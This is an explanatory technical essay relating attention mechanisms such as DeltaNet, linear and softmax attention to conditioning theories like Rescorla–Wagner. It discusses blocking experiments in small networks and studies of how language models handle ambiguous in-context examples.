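Suppose the key lists which cues are present, the value is the outcome, and the table holds the associative strengths. Then $k_t S_{t-1}$ is the combined prediction of all the cues present, the bracket is the prediction error, and $\beta_t$ is the product of salience and learning rate. DeltaNet's update is therefore the Rescorla–Wagner rule, extended to outcomes that consist of several numbers. Plain linear attention has no error term, so it strengthens the link between a cue and an outcome by the same amount whatever the model already predicted.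 Psychologists call this a contiguity or Hebbian rule.

This difference determines whether blocking is possible. Suppose cue A precedes an outcome $p$ times, and A and B then precede it together. In the control condition, an unrelated cue replaces A in the first phase. Qiao defines the blocking index as 1 minus the response to B in the blocked condition divided by the response in the control condition. With a learning rate of $\alpha$, each first-phase trial leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the error, so $(1-\alpha)^p$ remains when B appears. Every later gain for B is smaller than in the control condition by that same factor, and the number of joint trials cancels out:

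$$\text{blocking index} = 1-(1-\alpha)^p.$$

With a learning rate of 0.3 and eight first-phase trials, the index is 0.94. Under plain linear attention, B gains one unit per joint trial in both conditions, so the index is exactly 0.

The two rules also differ when a cue stops predicting the outcome. If A appears and nothing follows, the value is zero, so plain linear attention adds nothing to the table and can't unlearn the association. DeltaNet computes a negative error and weakens the association. A few examples in a prompt that show a proxy failing could therefore reduce the proxy's influence in DeltaNet but not in plain linear attention.

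### Blocking in trained networks

These results follow from the equations, and Qiao stresses that they aren't evidence about trained networks. A trained network learns its own keys, values and queries, and might learn ones that remove the competition. Qiao therefore trained small networks to recall outcomes from lists of 4 to 16 random cue–outcome pairs, then tested them on blocking sequences, which did not appear in training.

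One measure was how closely the network's output for B matched the direction of the outcome. By this measure, the blocking index was 0.084 for DeltaNet and 0.002 for plain linear attention. The two networks were about equally good at ordinary recall (0.82 and 0.85), so the difference isn't simply a failure to learn.

Both numbers are far below 0.94, partly because the measure uses the output's direction but not its size, so a weak association can score as high as a strong one. Qiao therefore added a summation test, which presents B together with another cue, G, that the prompt has paired with a different outcome. If B is blocked, the output should be close to G's outcome. Otherwise it should be a mixture of B's outcome and G's.

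The table gives results for single-layer networks. PH-attention is Qiao's variant based on the Pearce–Hall model, and softmax attention is the standard kind in language models.

| Attention | Counterpart in learning theory | Blocking index | Summation test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | Rescorla–Wagner | 0.084 | 0.103 |
| PH-attention | Pearce–Hall | 0.100 | 0.123 |
| Plain linear | Contiguity | 0.002 | 0.017 |
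| Linear with decay | Contiguity with a fading trace | −0.001 | 0.040 |
| Softmax | None | – | 0.014 |

Both measures separate the rules with an error term from those without one, but the gap is much larger on the blocking index. DeltaNet's blocking index is about 40 times that of plain linear attention, while its summation score is two and a half times that of linear attention with decay. In two-layer networks, DeltaNet again scored higher on both measures, though most of its average blocking index came from one of three runs.

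#### How the network encodes the cues

The formula assumes that the key for A and B together is the sum of their separate keys. In the main tests, Qiao built the cues so that this held for the inputs. When each cue was instead a random list of numbers and their combination was scaled to the length of a single cue, DeltaNet's index in the equations fell from 0.94 to 0.67. In two-layer networks with random cues, the first measure showed almost no blocking for any architecture. Qiao considers this a false negative, caused by a measure that could no longer detect the association.

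Before a language model's later layers process the phrase "red cross", earlier layers have mixed information from the two words. The resulting key may not be the sum of a key for redness and a key for shape, so the formula may not apply to proxies in text, even in a DeltaNet layer.

#### The Pearce–Hall variant

PH-attention keeps a record of past errors for each feature, so the network can learn faster about cues whose outcomes have been unpredictable. In a controlled test of the equations, it updated such cues about 1.75 times as fast as reliable ones. But it didn't improve accuracy, even on a task that should have favoured it because it mixed reliable and changeable cues. Over ten runs, PH-attention scored 0.755 and DeltaNet scored 0.759, which rules out an advantage for PH-attention of more than about a quarter of a percentage point.

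This seems to be because the network hardly used the mechanism during training. The setting that controls it started at zero, where PH-attention is identical to DeltaNet, and stayed close to zero. So a trained network may not show a kind of cue competition that its architecture allows.

### Softmax attention

Softmax attention doesn't compress what it has read into one table. It keeps every key and value, and answers a query $q$ with a weighted average of the values:

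$$\sum_j w_j v_j, \qquad w_j=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_j}}{\sum_i e^{q\cdot k_i}},$$

leaving out a scaling constant. It stores each value unchanged, whatever the earlier text already predicted, so there is no prediction error to share.

In the simplest blocking sequence, every stored value is the same outcome. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted average equals that outcome in both conditions and the index must be zero. The summation test is more informative because it includes a second outcome, but softmax scored only 0.014 on it. The earlier trials with A don't change what the network stores about A and B together, and they don't resemble B, so they make little difference when B is tested.

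Under softmax, stored items compete at retrieval, because giving one item more weight leaves less for the rest. The comparator hypothesis also places competition at test, but Qiao notes that no classical learning rule reproduces the kind found in softmax. Softmax lacks the usual effect of salience. When one of two cues was three times as salient as the other, networks with a table responded to it about three times as strongly, while softmax networks responded equally to both. Qiao calls the threefold difference overshadowing, but it also appears in plain linear attention, where the weaker cue would have been just as weak if trained alone.

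A large softmax model could still learn to correct errors using several layers. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B, a small language model, on prompts in which seven of ten examples fitted both the intended task and simple copying. The model still scored 95%. In a reduced version without the connections between examples, accuracy fell to 56%, mostly because the model copied. One possible explanation in the paper is that the unambiguous examples take in information from the ambiguous ones and then override them. Qiao's networks had at most two layers, were 128 numbers wide, and learned artificial lists instead of language, so the results don't rule out such mechanisms in larger models.

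A different use of conditioning theory might seem to show that large softmax models do follow Rescorla and Wagner. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, adapted the Rescorla–Wagner rule to describe how models combine accurate and misleading passages in a prompt. One fake news item among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%, and the adapted rule fitted the general pattern, in which the first bad passages do most of the damage. But the adaptation treats strengths as shares that add up to 1, and multiplies the strengths of the other passages by a constant $\gamma$. The error for passage type $i$ then becomes

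$$1-V_i-\gamma(1-V_i)=(1-\gamma)(1-V_i).$$

With $\gamma=1$, as in the original rule, this is always zero. With any smaller $\gamma$, the update depends only on the passage type's own strength, as in the theories that Rescorla and Wagner replaced. A good fit is therefore not evidence of blocking.

### Ambiguous examples

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* gave two versions of GPT-3 a written form of the maze problem. Each prompt contained 16 labelled examples in which two features predicted the label equally well. In one case, positive film reviews were labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews were labelled 0. The study then tested the models on texts where the features disagreed, such as positive restaurant reviews. Both versions relied much more on sentiment than on topic, and generally also more on sentiment than on length, punctuation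 or particular words.

One task was to judge whether one sentence implied another. When the prompts made the implication and the type of text (government documents or fiction) equally predictive, the basic version followed the type of text in 88% of tests, while the version trained to follow instructions did so in only 29%. Both versions were given equally predictive features, so the difference must have come from their earlier training.

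Predictive validity had less influence than conditioning theory would suggest. For the instruction-trained version, replacing half of the examples with ones that separated the features raised the use of a less preferred feature by 21 percentage points on average. Adding a written explanation to every example raised it by 34 points, although the labels still fitted both features. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* that random labels barely hurt performance across 12 models. No cue predicts random labels, so a learner that relied only on prediction error would learn nothing useful from them. The models were probably recognizing tasks they already knew.

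Newer models do benefit from examples that separate the possible rules. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested two Qwen models, the larger with 235 billion parameters, on prompts with two, four or eight examples. The examples were either ambiguous or sufficient to identify the task. Accuracy was higher with the examples that identified the task, and the difference generally grew as more examples were given.

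Deora, Vasudeva and colleagues (2025) tested the preference for simple rules directly in *In-Context Occam's Razor*. They gave GPT-4 strings of five to seven binary digits with labels that fitted both "copy the first digit" and "take the majority of three particular digits". On new strings where the rules disagreed, GPT-4 followed the first-digit rule. When the examples fitted only the majority rule, its answers agreed more with that rule. This supports the simplicity account, but the first digit may also be the most salient.

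Small transformers can learn during training to prefer simpler rules within a prompt. Deora and colleagues trained some on two kinds of sequence, one in which each symbol depended on the previous symbol and one in which it depended on the previous three. Given a new sequence of the simpler kind, these networks used the simpler rule, although the more complex one could describe the sequence equally well. Networks trained only on the more complex kind did not use the simpler rule.

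Bayesian statistics explains the preference through a penalty for complexity. With $V$ possible symbols and a sequence of length $T$, a rule that looks back $s$ symbols has a penalty of about

$$\frac{V^s(V-1)}{2}\log T.$$

For three symbols, this is $3\log T$ for a rule that looks back one symbol and $27\log T$ for a rule that looks back three. If both rules fit equally well and training made both kinds of sequence about equally common, the simpler rule is far more probable.

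### What a forecast needs to know

Whether cues compete within a prompt depends on the update rule and how training has shaped the model's use of it, so conditioning theory may not hold for every architecture. Because no weights change within a prompt, an experimenter can't measure salience by training a fresh copy of the model on each feature. The closest substitute is to make each feature the only one available in a prompt and count how many examples the model needs before it uses that feature.

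The choice of rule matters in practice because released models now mix several. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that a quarter of the layers in Qwen3.5, a family of language models, use full attention. *TokenGate* (2026) describes the others, in the two-billion-parameter version, as Gated DeltaNet layers, which combine the Rescorla–Wagner update with gradual forgetting. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compared related designs in models with 31.6 billion parameters, but scored them on knowledge, code, maths and common-sense tasks, which reveal little about cue competition. Giving the same blocking prompts to a mixed model and to a softmax model of similar size and training would show whether the difference Qiao found in small networks also appears in large ones.
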